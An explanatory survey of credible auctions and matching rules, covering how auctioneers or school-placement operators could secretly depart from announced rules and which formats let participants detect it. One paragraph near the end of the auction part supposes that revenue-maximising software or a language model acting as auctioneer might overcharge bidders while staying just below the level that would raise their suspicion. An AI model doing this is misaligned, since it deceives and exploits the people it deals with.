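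When bidders' values come from different distributions, the bidder with the highest value should not always win. Suppose Ann's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 2. Ann's virtual value is 2v − 1 and Bob's is 2v − 2, so in the best auction Bob wins only if his value exceeds Ann's by more than 0.5. If Ann has accepted a price of 0.6, Bob has to pay more than 1.1 to beat her. In an ordinary ascending auction, where both face the same price, the auctioneer would gain by secretly imposing a higher reserve on Bob.

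The remedy is to announce the handicap. The credible and strategy-proof format is then a virtual ascending auction, which raises each bidder's price so that their virtual values stay equal. The auctioneer will sometimes turn away a bidder who would have paid more than the winner. She could lower his price without his noticing, but if the announced handicap is optimal, this would not raise her average revenue. To set the optimal handicap, she needs a good estimate of each bidder's value distribution. Akbarpour and Li observe that strong bidders sometimes bid through proxies to avoid being handicapped, and an auctioneer who cannot tell bidders apart has reason to treat them alike.

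The *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020) also relaxes the assumption that bidders' values are independent. When values are correlated, one bidder's report helps predict another's value, and economists have designed auctions that use this to extract everything the object is worth to the winner. These auctions make each payment depend on other bidders' reports, and the usual sealed-bid versions are not credible. The supplement gives a case in which no format with more rounds can fix this. If the seller requires that no bidder ever regret telling the truth or taking part, and values have a suitable positive correlation, a modified ascending auction is both optimal and credible. When one bidder is left, the auctioneer sets that bidder's reserve price according to the prices at which the others quit. Credible and strategy-proof optimal auctions also exist for several identical items if each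 bidder wants only one.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that bidders do not share what they observe. Akbarpour and Li relax this by letting groups of bidders pool their observations, so that the auctioneer needs a single innocent explanation for each whole group. More sharing always makes cheating harder, but in a second-price auction it prevents cheating only if every bidder takes part. Suppose three bidders offer $10, $5 and $2, and the auctioneer charges the winner $9. The first two can pool everything they know and still conclude that the third must have bid $9.

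Complete sharing is rare for good reasons. To prevent collusion, many procurement authorities forbid bidders to confer. Akbarpour and Li also point to spectrum auctions in four European countries, including Ireland and Austria, where the auctioneer kept the losing bids secret after the sale. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed a narrower exchange. A trustworthy third party first receives and certifies all the bids, so that the seller cannot add a fake one later, and the seller then shows the winner the second-highest bid. Cryptography can now perform some of these checks without revealing the bids, although bidders have to trust the infrastructure.

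The assumption that the auctioneer cares only about revenue is reasonable for a business that earns a commission. In January 2020, eBay charged 10 per cent of the sale price in most categories, up to $750, so a higher price generally meant a higher fee. The assumption is much less reasonable for an official selling on behalf of the public. In a first-price auction with bids of $10 and $8, an official who favours the lower bidder can sell to him for $8 and tell the higher bidder that he lost. The deviation is safe because the excluded bidder will suppose that somebody offered more than $10. The format counts as credible only because a seller who wanted the money would not do this. A credible format therefore offers little protection against favouritism of the kind seen in the Washington school lottery.

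Vickrey worried about a different form of corruption, in which the top bidder and the selling agent would show the top bid to the second bidder, who would then know he could not win, and pay him to withdraw. With bids of $10, $5 and $2, the price would fall from $5 to $2, and the conspirators would share the $3 at the seller's expense. Vickrey thought this would be a serious disadvantage of second-price auctions if nobody could prevent it. He recommended publishing the final terms when an agent runs the sale, so that a bidder whom the agent had improperly passed over would at least find out.

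The model also treats detection as all or nothing. The seller can't make any deviation that a bidder could prove, but can make any deviation that has an innocent explanation, however far-fetched. Over repeated sales, a bidder can have strong evidence of cheating even if each sale has an innocent explanation. Suppose a bidder in the two-person example values each object at 0.8 and bids truthfully. When he wins an honest auction, the price is within 0.05 of his bid about one time in 16. Honest auctions would produce prices that close in five successive wins only about one time in a million. In Rothkopf and Harstad's model of repeated auctions, a trusted seller who cheats whenever it is profitable eventually destroys the trust that second-price auctions depend on.

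Reputation should therefore restrain an advertising exchange that holds many auctions a day more than a government that sells its telephone company once. But a careful exchange can take a small, irregular amount from each sale, which bidders can't detect unless they know how prices would be distributed in honest auctions. Even when bidders can detect cheating, that may not deter it. A winner who bid $10 and is billed $11 has proof, but may pay anyway if his business depends on the platform.

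The credibility of a first-price auction also depends on the auctioneer not reopening the sale after she sees the bids. Sornwanee points out that a winning bid reveals what the bidder would have paid. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed from zero and no reserve, each bids half his value, so a winning bid of 0.4 means a value of 0.8. The auctioneer could tell the winner that he had lost, then approach him under another name and offer the object for just under 0.8. He would accept, since he still gains a little. Akbarpour and Li exclude this by requiring the auctioneer to conclude the sale once she has the bids. That requirement is easier to enforce in an auction room than on a platform that can offer the same user another deal later.

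Lastly, the bidders have to know the reserve. If the auctioneer announces it publicly, she cannot quote one bidder a higher figure after seeing another's bid. But sellers often have private costs that affect the lowest price they will accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when such a seller tells each bidder the reserve privately, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible.

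## Limits of credibility: private costs, side deals and fake bidders

A freight broker knows the lowest price she can accept, and a homeowner knows how much he would mind moving. Bidders don't have this information, so they cannot work out what reserve price such a seller should set. Banchio and colleagues show how a seller can exploit this in a first-price auction if she tells each bidder the reserve privately.

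### Quoting two reserves

In their example, each of two bidders values an object at 1 or 2, with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. If it is 0, the optimal rule sets a reserve of 1 and permits bids of 1 or 5/3. If it is 0.7, the rule sets a reserve of 2 and permits only that bid. When the reserve is 1, a bidder with a value of 2 bids 5/3. He wins three times in four and gains 1/3 when he wins, so his average gain is 1/4. Bidding 1 would earn him no more.

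Suppose the cost is 0. The seller tells the first bidder that the reserve is 1, and he bids 5/3. If she now quotes the second bidder the same reserve, she will earn 5/3 whatever he does. Instead, she tells him that the reserve is 2. Half the time he declines, and she sells to the first bidder for 5/3. The other half he pays 2. Her expected revenue is

1/2 × 5/3 + 1/2 × 2 = 11/6,

or about 1.83 instead of 1.67. If the first bidder loses, he can suppose that his rival also bid 5/3 and won the tie. The second bidder can suppose that the seller's cost is 0.7.

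The winner still pays what he bid, so the usual check on a first-price auction doesn't reveal that the seller cheated earlier, when she told him which bids she would accept. As with overcharging in a second-price auction, she gains only while bidders trust her. A first bidder who expects her to use his bid as the next bidder's reserve will bid less, and she then earns less than if she could make a binding promise.

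Because this example has only two possible values and two possible costs, the seller could set a reserve of 2 whatever her cost and earn the same on average. She would then have no second figure to quote. She loses this option when values and costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller in an optimal first-price auction then has a profitable safe deviation with probability 1.

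For example, suppose two bidders have uniform values and the seller's cost is 0, so her proper reserve is 1/2. The first bidder has a value of 0.8 and bids about 0.56. The seller then quotes the second bidder a reserve of 0.56, which would be right for a seller with a cost of about 0.11. If the second bidder's value is below 0.56, he stays out, and the seller loses nothing because he would not have outbid the first bidder anyway. If his value is 0.7, he bids about 0.57 instead of the 0.53 he would have bid with a reserve of 1/2, and he wins even though the first bidder valued the object more.

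If no earlier bidder has met the reserve, the seller gains by lowering it slightly for the last bidder. That bidder does not know he is last, so he bids as though all the others were still competing.

### Why no sealed-bid auction escapes

Changing the payment rule does not help. Banchio and colleagues prove that with a private cost of this kind, no static auction is both optimal and credible. Their argument eliminates the alternatives in turn:

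1. Losers cannot pay anything. A seller whose cost is close to the highest possible value earns almost nothing from an honest sale. She would do better to collect the losers' payments, tell every bidder that somebody else had won, and keep the object.
2. The winner must pay his own bid, for the same reason as when the seller's cost is public.
3. The permitted bids cannot depend on the seller's cost. If they did, she could wait until she had heard from all but one bidder and then show the last one whichever set of bids suited her.
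4. She can therefore use her private cost only at the end, by refusing to sell if the best bid does not exceed it. In effect, she has a secret reserve equal to her cost.

An auction of this kind cannot earn the maximum. With uniform values, a seller with a cost of 0 should sell to anyone whose value is above 0.5, while a seller with a cost of 0.2 should sell only to those above 0.6. But if both accept the same bids and somebody offers 0.5, the seller with the cost of 0.2 will take it because she still profits, and so she sells too often.

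The loss can be small. Suppose two bidders have uniform values and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Her average profit would be about 0.266 if bidders could trust her to set the right reserve for her cost, but it is 0.246 with a single public minimum bid of 0.625. Banchio and colleagues find that she can raise it to 0.263 by also accepting bids of exactly 0.5, but nothing between 0.5 and 0.625. When her cost is 0.5, she turns down bids of 0.5, and bidders have no reason to doubt that she will.

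### Ascending and descending prices

The ascending auction remains optimal and credible when the seller's cost is private. The general argument from the previous section still applies, because a bidder's best strategy does not depend on what he believes about the seller's cost or reserve.

Another, more direct explanation is that the seller can go back to an earlier bidder and ask for more in an ascending auction, but not in a first-price auction. In a first-price auction, a seller who holds a bid of 0.56 can gain only by pressing the next bidder. In an ascending auction, if the first bidder has accepted 0.6, she does best to ask the second whether he will beat 0.6 and then let the two compete, which the rule already requires.

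The Dutch, or descending, auction loses its credibility when the seller's cost is private. Suppose again that values are 1 or 2, with three bidders and a seller whose cost is 0.7. Her reserve should be 2, and the first two bidders have declined that price. If she also quotes 2 to the last bidder, she earns 1.3 half the time, or 0.65 on average. If she instead pretends that her cost is 0 and her reserve is 1, he will pay 1 if his value is 1. If his value is 2, he will accept at about 1.86, because he thinks he has two rivals. She then earns about 0.73 on average after her cost. With only two bidders, the last one would bid less aggressively, and the deception would not increase her profit.

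Banchio and colleagues suggest this may explain why so many informal sales, such as house sales, involve several rounds of offers. In such sales, a buyer is unlikely to be able to check what the broker told anyone else.

### Announcements and secret deals

A seller can restore the credibility of a first-price auction by announcing her reserve publicly before she contacts anyone. A public deadline for bids also works, even if she gives each bidder the reserve in private. If she accepts bids only at noon on Sunday, as in some property sales, she has to quote every reserve before she sees any bids.

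Neither remedy is always practical. A seller may want to approach only a few traders and hide the sale from everyone else, and losing bidders may not want others to know they took part. Goods may also become available at a moment only the seller observes, which makes a fixed deadline harder to enforce.

An announcement also cannot show what the seller did beforehand. Banchio and colleagues return to the two bidders with values of 1 or 2 and suppose that, before the announcement, a seller with a cost of 0 offers the first bidder a choice between bidding 1 and bidding 1.48. If he chooses 1, she will announce a reserve of 1 and run the auction as usual. If he chooses 1.48, she will announce a reserve of 2 and, if the other bidder does not meet it, quietly sell to the first bidder for 1.48.

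A first bidder with a value of 2 accepts the deal. He gains 0.52 half the time, an average of 0.26, compared with 0.25 in the honest auction. The seller receives either 2 or 1.48, an average of 1.74 instead of 1.67. Their combined gain comes entirely from the second bidder. When his value is 2, he now pays 2 for an object he would otherwise have had an even chance of getting for 5/3. He sees a publicly announced reserve, so he has no grounds for complaint.

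Banchio and colleagues call a credible auction strongly credible if the auctioneer and one bidder have no secret joint plan that benefits them both and leaves every other bidder with an innocent explanation for what they see. The optimal ascending auction meets this standard, but the first-price auction can fail it even with a public reserve, as the example shows.

The definition covers only deals that the seller proposes to a single bidder before she has heard from anyone. It leaves out an official who opens the envelopes and then tells a friend what to bid. Banchio and colleagues note that a bidder who accepts a secret deal learns that the seller cheats, so she may lose his trust in later sales.

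A platform can also cheat after the auction, as in Sornwanee's example of a seller who returns to the winner under another name and asks for more. In the usual analysis, the bidder is safe because he will not pay more than he bid, but he cannot commit to refusing. With n bidders whose values are uniform, each bids (n − 1)/n of his value, so with 20 bidders the platform could raise the price by only about 5 per cent before exceeding the winner's value. Sornwanee calls an arrangement "very credible" if it survives when the platform can choose any buyer and any price after reading the bids. The model is narrow, since it assumes uniform values and allows the platform only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with no further offers to anyone if the buyer refuses. Sornwanee works out only the case of a single bidder, where the price must be 1/2 whatever the bidder says. If some message earned a lower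 price, the bidder would send it whatever his value, and the platform would then have no reason to keep the price low.

### Fake bidders

A seller can also bid in her own auction. eBay prohibits this, but *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors were fake. The paper studies which auction formats make fake bids unprofitable, so that nobody has to detect them.

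In this model, bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, and bidders do not know which of their rivals are real. The seller's fake bidders see every earlier move. An auction is weakly shill-proof if the seller earns the most on average by never entering a fake bid. It is strongly shill-proof if she could not profit from a fake bid even if she knew exactly how much every real bidder was willing to pay.

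The ascending auction with the optimal reserve is only weakly shill-proof. A seller who does not know how high the last bidder will go risks losing the sale, but one who knows he will pay $100 can safely bid him up to $99. In a Dutch auction, a fake bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the object, so knowing the bidders' values does not help her. Komo and colleagues prove that among revenue-maximising auctions in which everyone sees every move, only the Dutch auction with the right reserve is strongly shill-proof. In any other such auction, a bidder can at some point show interest without ending the auction, and a fake bidder can use that moment to raise the price others must beat or make the competition look stronger. The result does not cover sealed first-price auctions, where bidders do not see each other's bids and a fake bid has no effect on what real bidders pay.

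This result favours the Dutch auction, but the ascending auction has the advantage when the seller's cost is private. Komo and colleagues assume everyone knows that the object is worth nothing to the seller, so she cannot misrepresent her cost. Strong shill-proofness matters most when the seller knows a lot about buyers, as an online platform with years of purchase records may.

Komo and colleagues also show that every revenue-maximising auction that is strongly shill-proof is credible, and that every credible one is weakly shill-proof. A lying auctioneer is more dangerous than a fake bidder because she can tell each participant something different, while a fake bidder has to make real moves in the auction and accept the consequences.

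One of their formats passes the weak test for fake bids but fails the credibility test. The price rises in the usual way to a set level, say $6. Anyone still in then submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the real bidders would pay $10 and $7. To submit a fake sealed bid, the seller must keep her fake bidder in up to $6, before she knows whether the real bidders will go that far. If they quit, she has sold the object to herself. When very high values are rare enough, this risk outweighs the gain. An auctioneer who communicates privately with bidders can avoid the risk by waiting for the sealed bids of $10 and $7, then telling the winner that the second-highest bid was $9.

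The format is much quicker than a full ascending auction, but it cannot be cut to a single round. Komo and colleagues prove that if each bidder acts only once, a revenue-maximising auction cannot be both strategy-proof and weakly shill-proof. This result extends the trilemma of the previous section.

An efficient auction always gives the object to the real bidder who values it most, so it cannot have a reserve price. Without a reserve, fake bids are profitable in an ascending auction. A Dutch auction with no reserve removes the incentive to make them, and so can a hybrid in which the price starts at an intermediate level, rises if anyone bids and falls if nobody does. Fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney and a flower auction in Istanbul work roughly this way, although Komo and colleagues do not suggest that the organisers chose the format to deter fake bids.

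These results also assume that fake bidders can affect an auction only by bidding. If the seller can make the auction look crowded before it starts, real bidders in a first-price or Dutch auction may offer more even if no fake bidder bids. Komo and colleagues cite work by Zeng in which only a fixed posted price prevents this kind of manipulation. Requiring a deposit with every bid would at least make fake bidders more expensive.

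### What sellers do when they can cheat

All of this theory assumes that sellers cheat whenever they can profit from it undetected. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, by the economists Ahrash Dianat and Mikhail Freer, tests that assumption in a laboratory experiment at the University of East Anglia. Groups of two buyers and one seller traded an imaginary item for tokens worth five pence each. Each buyer's value for the item was a random whole number from 0 to 100. Subjects kept their roles for ten rounds but changed partners anonymously after each one, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

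The main experiment had 285 subjects. Some took part in first-price or second-price auctions in which the computer enforced the rule. The remaining 144, including 48 sellers, took part in second-price auctions in which the seller saw both bids, chose the winner and set any price up to the winner's bid. The instructions stated the second-price rule to everyone, along with the fact that the seller could break it.

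Of the 48 sellers, 45 broke the rule by overcharging, 22 in some rounds and 23 in every round. The theory predicts that sellers will take the winner's full bid every time, but only six did. On average, sellers took about 60 per cent of the gap between the two bids, so with bids of 80 and 50 the price would be 68. In 20 per cent of auctions they charged exactly the second-highest bid. They were four percentage points more likely to overcharge for every ten tokens added to the gap. They seldom tampered with the allocation, and the higher bidder won in 99 per cent of auctions.

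Buyers seem to have expected partial cheating. The table gives their bids as a share of their values, estimated across all rounds, and the average price in tokens.

| Auction | Bid, theory | Bid, observed | Price, theory | Price, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 50% | 74% | 33 | 50 |
| Second-price, seller can cheat | 50% | 83% | 33 | 53 |
| Second-price, rule enforced | 100% | 101% | 33 | 36 |

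Buyers lowered their bids, but not enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and sellers who could cheat earned 17 tokens more per auction than sellers who had to follow the same rule. They also earned slightly more than sellers in the first-price auction, but that difference was not statistically significant in the last five rounds.

Dianat and Freer attribute the sellers' restraint to an aversion to breaking rules. In their model, a seller feels some discomfort at breaking the rule at all, and more as she takes a larger share of the gap. She therefore charges the correct price when there is little to gain and otherwise stops short of the full bid. Kindness towards buyers could produce similar prices, so Dianat and Freer ran an experiment with 72 new subjects. Sellers had the same powers, but the instructions left out the second-price rule. These sellers took about 87 per cent of the gap,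 and buyers bid 75 per cent of their values, almost the same as in a first-price auction.

Kindness alone would not explain why sellers took more once the rule was gone. It is less clear how the rule restrained them. They may have felt guilty about breaking it, or they may have taken it as a guide to a normal price. In a separate task, 43 of the 48 sellers reported a number truthfully when a lie would have gone unpunished and could have earned them money. At least 40 of those 43 overcharged somebody in the auctions, so honesty in the separate task was a poor predictor of honesty in the auctions.

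The experiment does not address whether this restraint carries over to software set to maximise revenue. A pricing program has no discomfort to weigh against the extra tokens unless its designer builds in an equivalent. The owner might be reluctant to set it to maximise revenue, but would have to overcome that reluctance only once, not at every sale. A language model acting as auctioneer might, like the human sellers, charge less when its instructions state a rule, but the behaviour of 48 people is no evidence that it would. A program might also charge less than the full bid because prices close to it would eventually make bidders suspicious. A bidder who saw only the prices could not distinguish that caution from partial respect for the rule.

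## Which matching rules can be altered without anyone noticing

Prices usually don't decide who gets school places, medical training posts or public housing. An operator of such a system gains no revenue by breaking its rule, but can still break it by mistake or to favour a friend's child. Whether anyone notices depends on the rule and on what the operator publishes.

In a matching problem, each student submits a ranking of schools. Each school has a quota (its number of seats) and a priority order over the students, which may reflect distance, siblings or test scores. The rule uses the rankings, priorities and quotas to place students. Sirguiado and Xie cite a count in which 60 per cent of countries with more than two million residents use at least one centralised system to assign students to schools.

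### A change that nobody can see

Deferred acceptance, the most common rule in higher education, works in rounds:

1. Each student applies to the school she ranks first.
2. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its quota, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to her next choice. That school compares her with the students it is holding, and may now reject one of them.
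4. When no school rejects anyone, the placements become final.

Suppose school A has one seat and school B has two. A's priority order is student 1, then 2, then 3. Each student applies to their first choice, which is B for student 1 and A for students 2 and 3. A keeps student 2 because she has higher priority than student 3. Student 3 then applies to B, which has room for both him and student 1.

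If the operator sends student 3 to A and student 2 to B, and each student learns only their own placement, none of them can tell that it broke the rules. Student 1 got the school she wanted. Student 3 can assume that the other two preferred B. Student 2 can assume that student 1, who has higher priority, took the seat at A.

If the operator publishes all the placements, student 2 will see that student 3 is at A. She wanted A and has higher priority there than student 3, so deferred acceptance could not have produced that result, whatever the other two students had asked for.

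Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching. A matching is stable if no student is assigned to a school she finds unacceptable, and no student prefers to her own school one that has an empty seat or has admitted a student with lower priority. Several stable matchings may exist. Deferred acceptance picks the one that every student likes at least as much as any other, and it is also strategy-proof.

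### The Boston rule and top trading cycles

The Boston rule, also called immediate acceptance, is the most common matching rule in primary and secondary education. Students apply in rounds, as in deferred acceptance, but every acceptance is final. A student rejected by her first choice may find her second choice already filled by students who ranked it first.

Under top trading cycles, each student points to her favourite school among those with seats left, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Following these links from student to school to student eventually leads around a cycle. The students in the cycle in effect trade their priorities, and each gets a seat at the school she points to. They then leave, and the process repeats with the remaining students and seats.

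The three rules can produce three different results from the same reports. Suppose East, West and Central have one seat each. East's priority order is Quinn, Rosa, Pia, and West's is Pia, Quinn, Rosa. Rosa has the highest priority at Central. The students' rankings are:

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | East | West | Central |
| Quinn | West | Central | East |
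| Rosa | East | Central | West |

The placements are then:

| Rule | Pia | Quinn | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | West | Central | East |
| Boston rule | Central | West | East |
| Top trading cycles | East | West | Central |

Under the Boston rule, East takes Rosa and West takes Quinn in the first round, so Pia is too late for West despite having the highest priority there. Under top trading cycles, Quinn has the highest priority at East and Pia at West, and they trade, so Pia gets East even though Rosa has higher priority there than Pia. Neither result is stable, but both rules are efficient, meaning no other placements would make one student better off without making another worse off.

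Deferred acceptance is not always efficient. Suppose Quinn prefers East to Central, and nothing else changes. When Pia displaces Quinn from West, Quinn now displaces Rosa from East, and Rosa goes to Central. Pia ends up at West and Quinn at East, and both would rather swap. Rosa's application to East didn't help her, but it kept the other two from their first choices.

A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance lets students waive such priorities, so Pia and Quinn get their swap. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (Pápai, 2026) reports that a restricted version recently became an option in Flemish secondary-school admissions.

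### Changes that favour someone

Akbarpour and Li could use the auctioneer's revenue to decide whether a deviation was worth making. A school system has no such figure, so Sirguiado and Xie use the students' interests instead. A safe deviation must leave every student with an innocent explanation and give at least one student a place she prefers to the one the stated rule would have given her. A rule is credible if it permits no such deviation, whatever rankings the students submit. Students know all the priorities and quotas but not each other's rankings. Each sees her own placement and may also see some or all of the other students' placements.

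Of the common rules, only deferred acceptance meets this standard, and only if students see enough of the placements. To compare rules that fail it, Sirguiado and Xie call rule A more credible than rule B if, whenever the operator has a safe deviation under A, it also has one under B.

Deferred acceptance is more credible than any other stable rule, however much the students see. Under any stable rule, a student can tell that a result is wrong if she sees that a school she prefers has an empty seat or has admitted a lower-priority student. Students can therefore detect the same changes under every stable rule, and the rules differ only in whether an undetected change would help anyone. Deferred acceptance already gives each student her best stable placement, so it leaves the operator the fewest opportunities to favour a student. If the operator publishes every placement, only a switch to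 another stable matching could go unnoticed. Deferred acceptance is the only stable rule under which no student would gain from such a switch, so it is the only one that is credible in this case.

It is also strictly more credible than the Boston rule, again regardless of how much the students see. Under the Boston rule, priorities matter only between students who apply to a school in the same round. With the original rankings in the example of Pia, Quinn and Rosa, an operator who had announced the Boston rule could favour Pia by giving her West and sending Quinn to Central. Even if the operator published every placement, Quinn could suppose that Pia had also ranked West first and had won on priority, and Pia could suppose that Quinn had ranked Central first.

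How deferred acceptance compares with the two efficient rules depends on whether placements are published. If students see every placement, deferred acceptance is strictly more credible than both. An operator who had announced top trading cycles could favour Rosa by giving her East and sending Pia to West and Quinn to Central. Pia could suppose that Quinn had wanted Central and had traded East to Rosa for it, and Quinn could suppose that Pia had preferred to stay at West.

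If students see only their own placements, the ranking reverses, and both efficient rules are strictly more credible than deferred acceptance. A student can no longer compare her priority with that of whoever got the school she wanted, so she can't check whether the result is stable. Deferred acceptance could also give her any single placement that an efficient rule could. An operator who has announced deferred acceptance can therefore use an efficient rule instead without being caught, even when the two results differ.

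For example, when Quinn prefers East to Central, the operator can secretly let Pia and Quinn swap, and Rosa still goes to Central. If the announced rule had been top trading cycles or the efficiency-adjusted variant, the swap would have been the proper result. The operator would then have had no safe deviation, because Pia is guaranteed at least West and Quinn at least East. It could only undo the swap, which would help nobody.

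Sirguiado and Xie believe that most real systems are closer to showing students only their own placements, so they suggest that the efficient rules may be preferable. But the reversal is a fairly weak reason to switch. The secret swap overrides Rosa's priority, but it improves two placements and worsens none. Parents have more to fear from the change at school A, which took student 2's seat, yet the ranking treats both kinds of deviation equally. Even if the efficient rules are more credible, an operator can often still favour someone under them without being detected.

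The operator also has to publish every placement to everyone. If Pia and Quinn see every placement but Rosa sees only her own, the operator can still make the swap, because Rosa is the only one with grounds to object.

### Lotteries, short lists and reserved seats

Many schools sort students into broad priority groups and use a lottery to break ties. A student may know her own position in the resulting order but not anyone else's. In that case deferred acceptance is no longer credible, even if the operator publishes every placement. If A's order came from a lottery, student 2 would know only that she came second. If she then saw student 3 placed at A, she could suppose that he had come first.

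When schools break ties by lottery, publishing all placements no longer makes deferred acceptance more credible than the efficient rules, although it remains more credible than the Boston rule and other stable rules. If every student is tied at every school and the schools may draw separate lotteries, the efficient rules are strictly more credible than deferred acceptance, however many placements the students see. If the schools instead share one lottery, the three rules give identical results because students choose in lottery order. An operator who relies on deferred acceptance for credibility must therefore disclose enough about the lottery as well as the placements.

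More than 80 per cent of centralised systems in primary and secondary education limit how many schools a student may list. Sirguiado and Xie show that their rankings of matching rules still hold under such limits, as long as students may list at least two schools.

They also compare two ways of helping minority students under deferred acceptance. One reserves seats for them but lets others take any that they don't claim, and the other caps the number of majority students. Reserves are strictly more credible if the reserve and the cap add up to each school's quota and students can't see where majority students are placed, apart from their own placement. A cap can leave seats empty, and the operator can quietly give one to a favoured student.

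### How many participants have to compare notes

So far, each student has had to judge the result alone. Students could also pool what they know, as the bidders in the opening example of the $10 and $5 sale could have done. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, ask how many students would need to do this to detect a deviation from the stated rules. Members of a group share their rankings, priority scores and placements with each other, but don't know anyone else's. The group detects a deviation if an honest operator could not have given its members their results, whatever people outside the group reported.

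The auditability index is the size of the smallest group that can detect a deviation, in the worst case over all possible reports and all possible deviations. A low index is good. Any change counts, whether or not it helps anyone, because the measure is meant to cover errors as well as favouritism. With N participants, the main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Auditability index |
|---|---|
| Students choose in a fixed order | 2 |
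| Boston rule | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | N |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | N |
| Top trading cycles | At least the length of the longest possible trading cycle |
| First-price auction | 2 |
| All-pay auction | 2 |
| Second-price auction | N |

To show that two students are always enough under the Boston rule, Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, look for the earliest mistake:

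1. Find the first round in which the rule would have accepted some student at a school, but the operator placed her elsewhere. The operator has correctly placed everyone whom the rule accepted in earlier rounds.
2. The better schools on her list had already filled up by then, so her actual placement is worse than the seat she lost.
3. Somebody else has that seat. He cannot have ranked the school high enough to apply in an earlier round, because the school still had room and would have accepted him.
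4. He therefore either ranked the school lower than she did, or ranked it in the same position and had lower priority.

By comparing their rankings and priorities, these two can see that the Boston rule would never have chosen him over her. In the earlier example, Quinn ranked West first and Pia ranked it second, so together they could prove that Pia should not have got it.

Deferred acceptance is at the other extreme, because one student's application can set off a chain of rejections that ends far from where it began. Suppose Quinn prefers East to Central, as before, but Rosa now wants Central most. The correct result gives all three their first choices, with Pia at East and Quinn at West. The operator swaps Pia and Quinn, so each gets their second choice.

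Pia and Quinn can share everything they know and still find an innocent explanation. Rosa might have applied to East and displaced Pia. Pia would then have displaced Quinn from West, and Quinn would have displaced Rosa from East, leaving Rosa at Central. Only Rosa can rule this out. If Pia is missing from the group instead, the others can suppose that she wanted West, and if Quinn is missing, they can suppose that Quinn wanted East.

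The same argument works for any number of students if each additional student has a different first-choice school and a priority at East between Quinn's and Pia's. Any one of them could have started the chain, so a group missing even one student cannot be certain. Grigoryan and Möller also show that the worst case remains N even if the operator publishes every ranking, every placement and each school's cutoff, as long as students' priority scores stay private.

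The index jumps abruptly from 2 to N. Chinese college admissions have used "parallel" rules, which group each applicant's choices into bands and make acceptances final at the end of each band. With one choice per band, this is the Boston rule and the index is 2, but with two choices per band the index is N.

Under top trading cycles, the operator can cancel a trade and leave everyone in the cycle with the seat where they had the highest priority. To detect this, everyone in the cycle may have to share what they know, because if one person is missing, the others could explain the result by supposing that this person refused to trade.

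The auction results follow the same pattern as credibility. In a first-price auction, the winner alone can detect a wrong price, and if the wrong bidder wins, that bidder and the highest bidder can prove it together. A second-price auction needs every bidder to check the result, for the reason given earlier. Grigoryan and Möller assume that one of the bidders always gets the object. If the operator could keep it and tell all the bidders they had lost, the index of a first-price auction would also be N, because any bidder left out of the check might have been the winner.

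Rules with reserved places fall in between. Suppose an operator has 100 places, of which 20 are reserved for low-income applicants. If it fills the reserved places first, 22 people are always enough to detect a deviation. If it fills the open places first, detecting one takes at least 81 people in the worst case.

Under almost every rule, it takes at least two people together to detect some deviations. Grigoryan and Möller prove that if a single person can always detect a deviation, there are some allocations the rule never produces, so it cannot always give everyone their first choice when that is possible.

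A low index also helps an inspector who sees only a sample of the records. If the inspector draws 10 per cent of the files at random, the chance of including a particular pair is about 1 per cent. But for a rule with an index of N, the inspector cannot prove the worst-case deviation if even one file is missing.

Detection can be unlikely in practice even when the index is 2. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, and the right two people have to find each other. One of them is often the person who benefited and so has no reason to cooperate. The index also applies only when the recorded priorities are accurate, so it does not cover errors like the miscalculated distances in Gothenburg.

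### When any change counts

In *Transparent matching mechanisms*, Möller (2026) returns to students who judge only the result, but sets a stricter standard than credibility. A rule is transparent if it allows no safe deviation, not even one that helps nobody. Students know all the priorities and see every placement, but not each other's rankings. Möller considers only strategy-proof rules, which excludes the Boston rule.

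Under deferred acceptance, the operator can switch to any other stable matching without anyone noticing, but not to an unstable one. If the new matching is unstable, some student will see a vacant seat or a lower-priority student at a school she prefers. If it is stable, each student can suppose that everyone else got their first choice, in which case deferred acceptance would have produced what she sees. This is why the exchange that gives Pia and Quinn their second choices goes unnoticed. Pia wanted East but sees Quinn there, who has higher priority at that school, and Quinn wanted West but sees that Pia, who is there, has higher priority.

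Deferred acceptance is transparent only if there is never more than one stable matching. This requires all schools to rank the students in the same order, in which case the students choose in turn. An efficient, strategy-proof rule is transparent only if it also has students choose one at a time, although who chooses next may depend on what earlier students took.

Most practical matching rules can be altered without anyone noticing, but the changes that go undetected depend on the rule. An operator who announces deferred acceptance can secretly depart from it only if the resulting matching is still stable. An operator who announces top trading cycles, which is supposed to be efficient, may be able to leave students with placements they would rather swap. No student can detect this inefficiency alone, because she would have to know that someone else also wanted to trade.

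Boston's school authorities considered deferred acceptance and top trading cycles in 2005 and chose deferred acceptance. They thought the "behind-the-scenes mechanized trading" in top trading cycles made the process less transparent. Möller's results give that view some support.

If students knew that the operator would use only a strategy-proof rule, deferred acceptance would become transparent, since no other stable rule is strategy-proof. Top trading cycles would still not be transparent under some priority orders. But students can't tell from a single set of placements whether the operator used a strategy-proof rule, so this assurance would have to come from elsewhere.

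### Why deferred acceptance ranks both best and worst

With full publication, deferred acceptance is the most credible of the common rules, but it has the worst possible auditability index. The Boston rule has an auditability index of 2 but is not credible. The three measures differ in what participants can see and what counts as a deviation.

| | Sirguiado and Xie | Möller | Grigoryan and Möller |
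|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each student alone | Each student alone | A group that pools its information |
| Placements they see | Their own, some or all | All | The group's |
| Rankings they know | Their own | Their own | The group's |
| Priorities they know | All | All | The group's |
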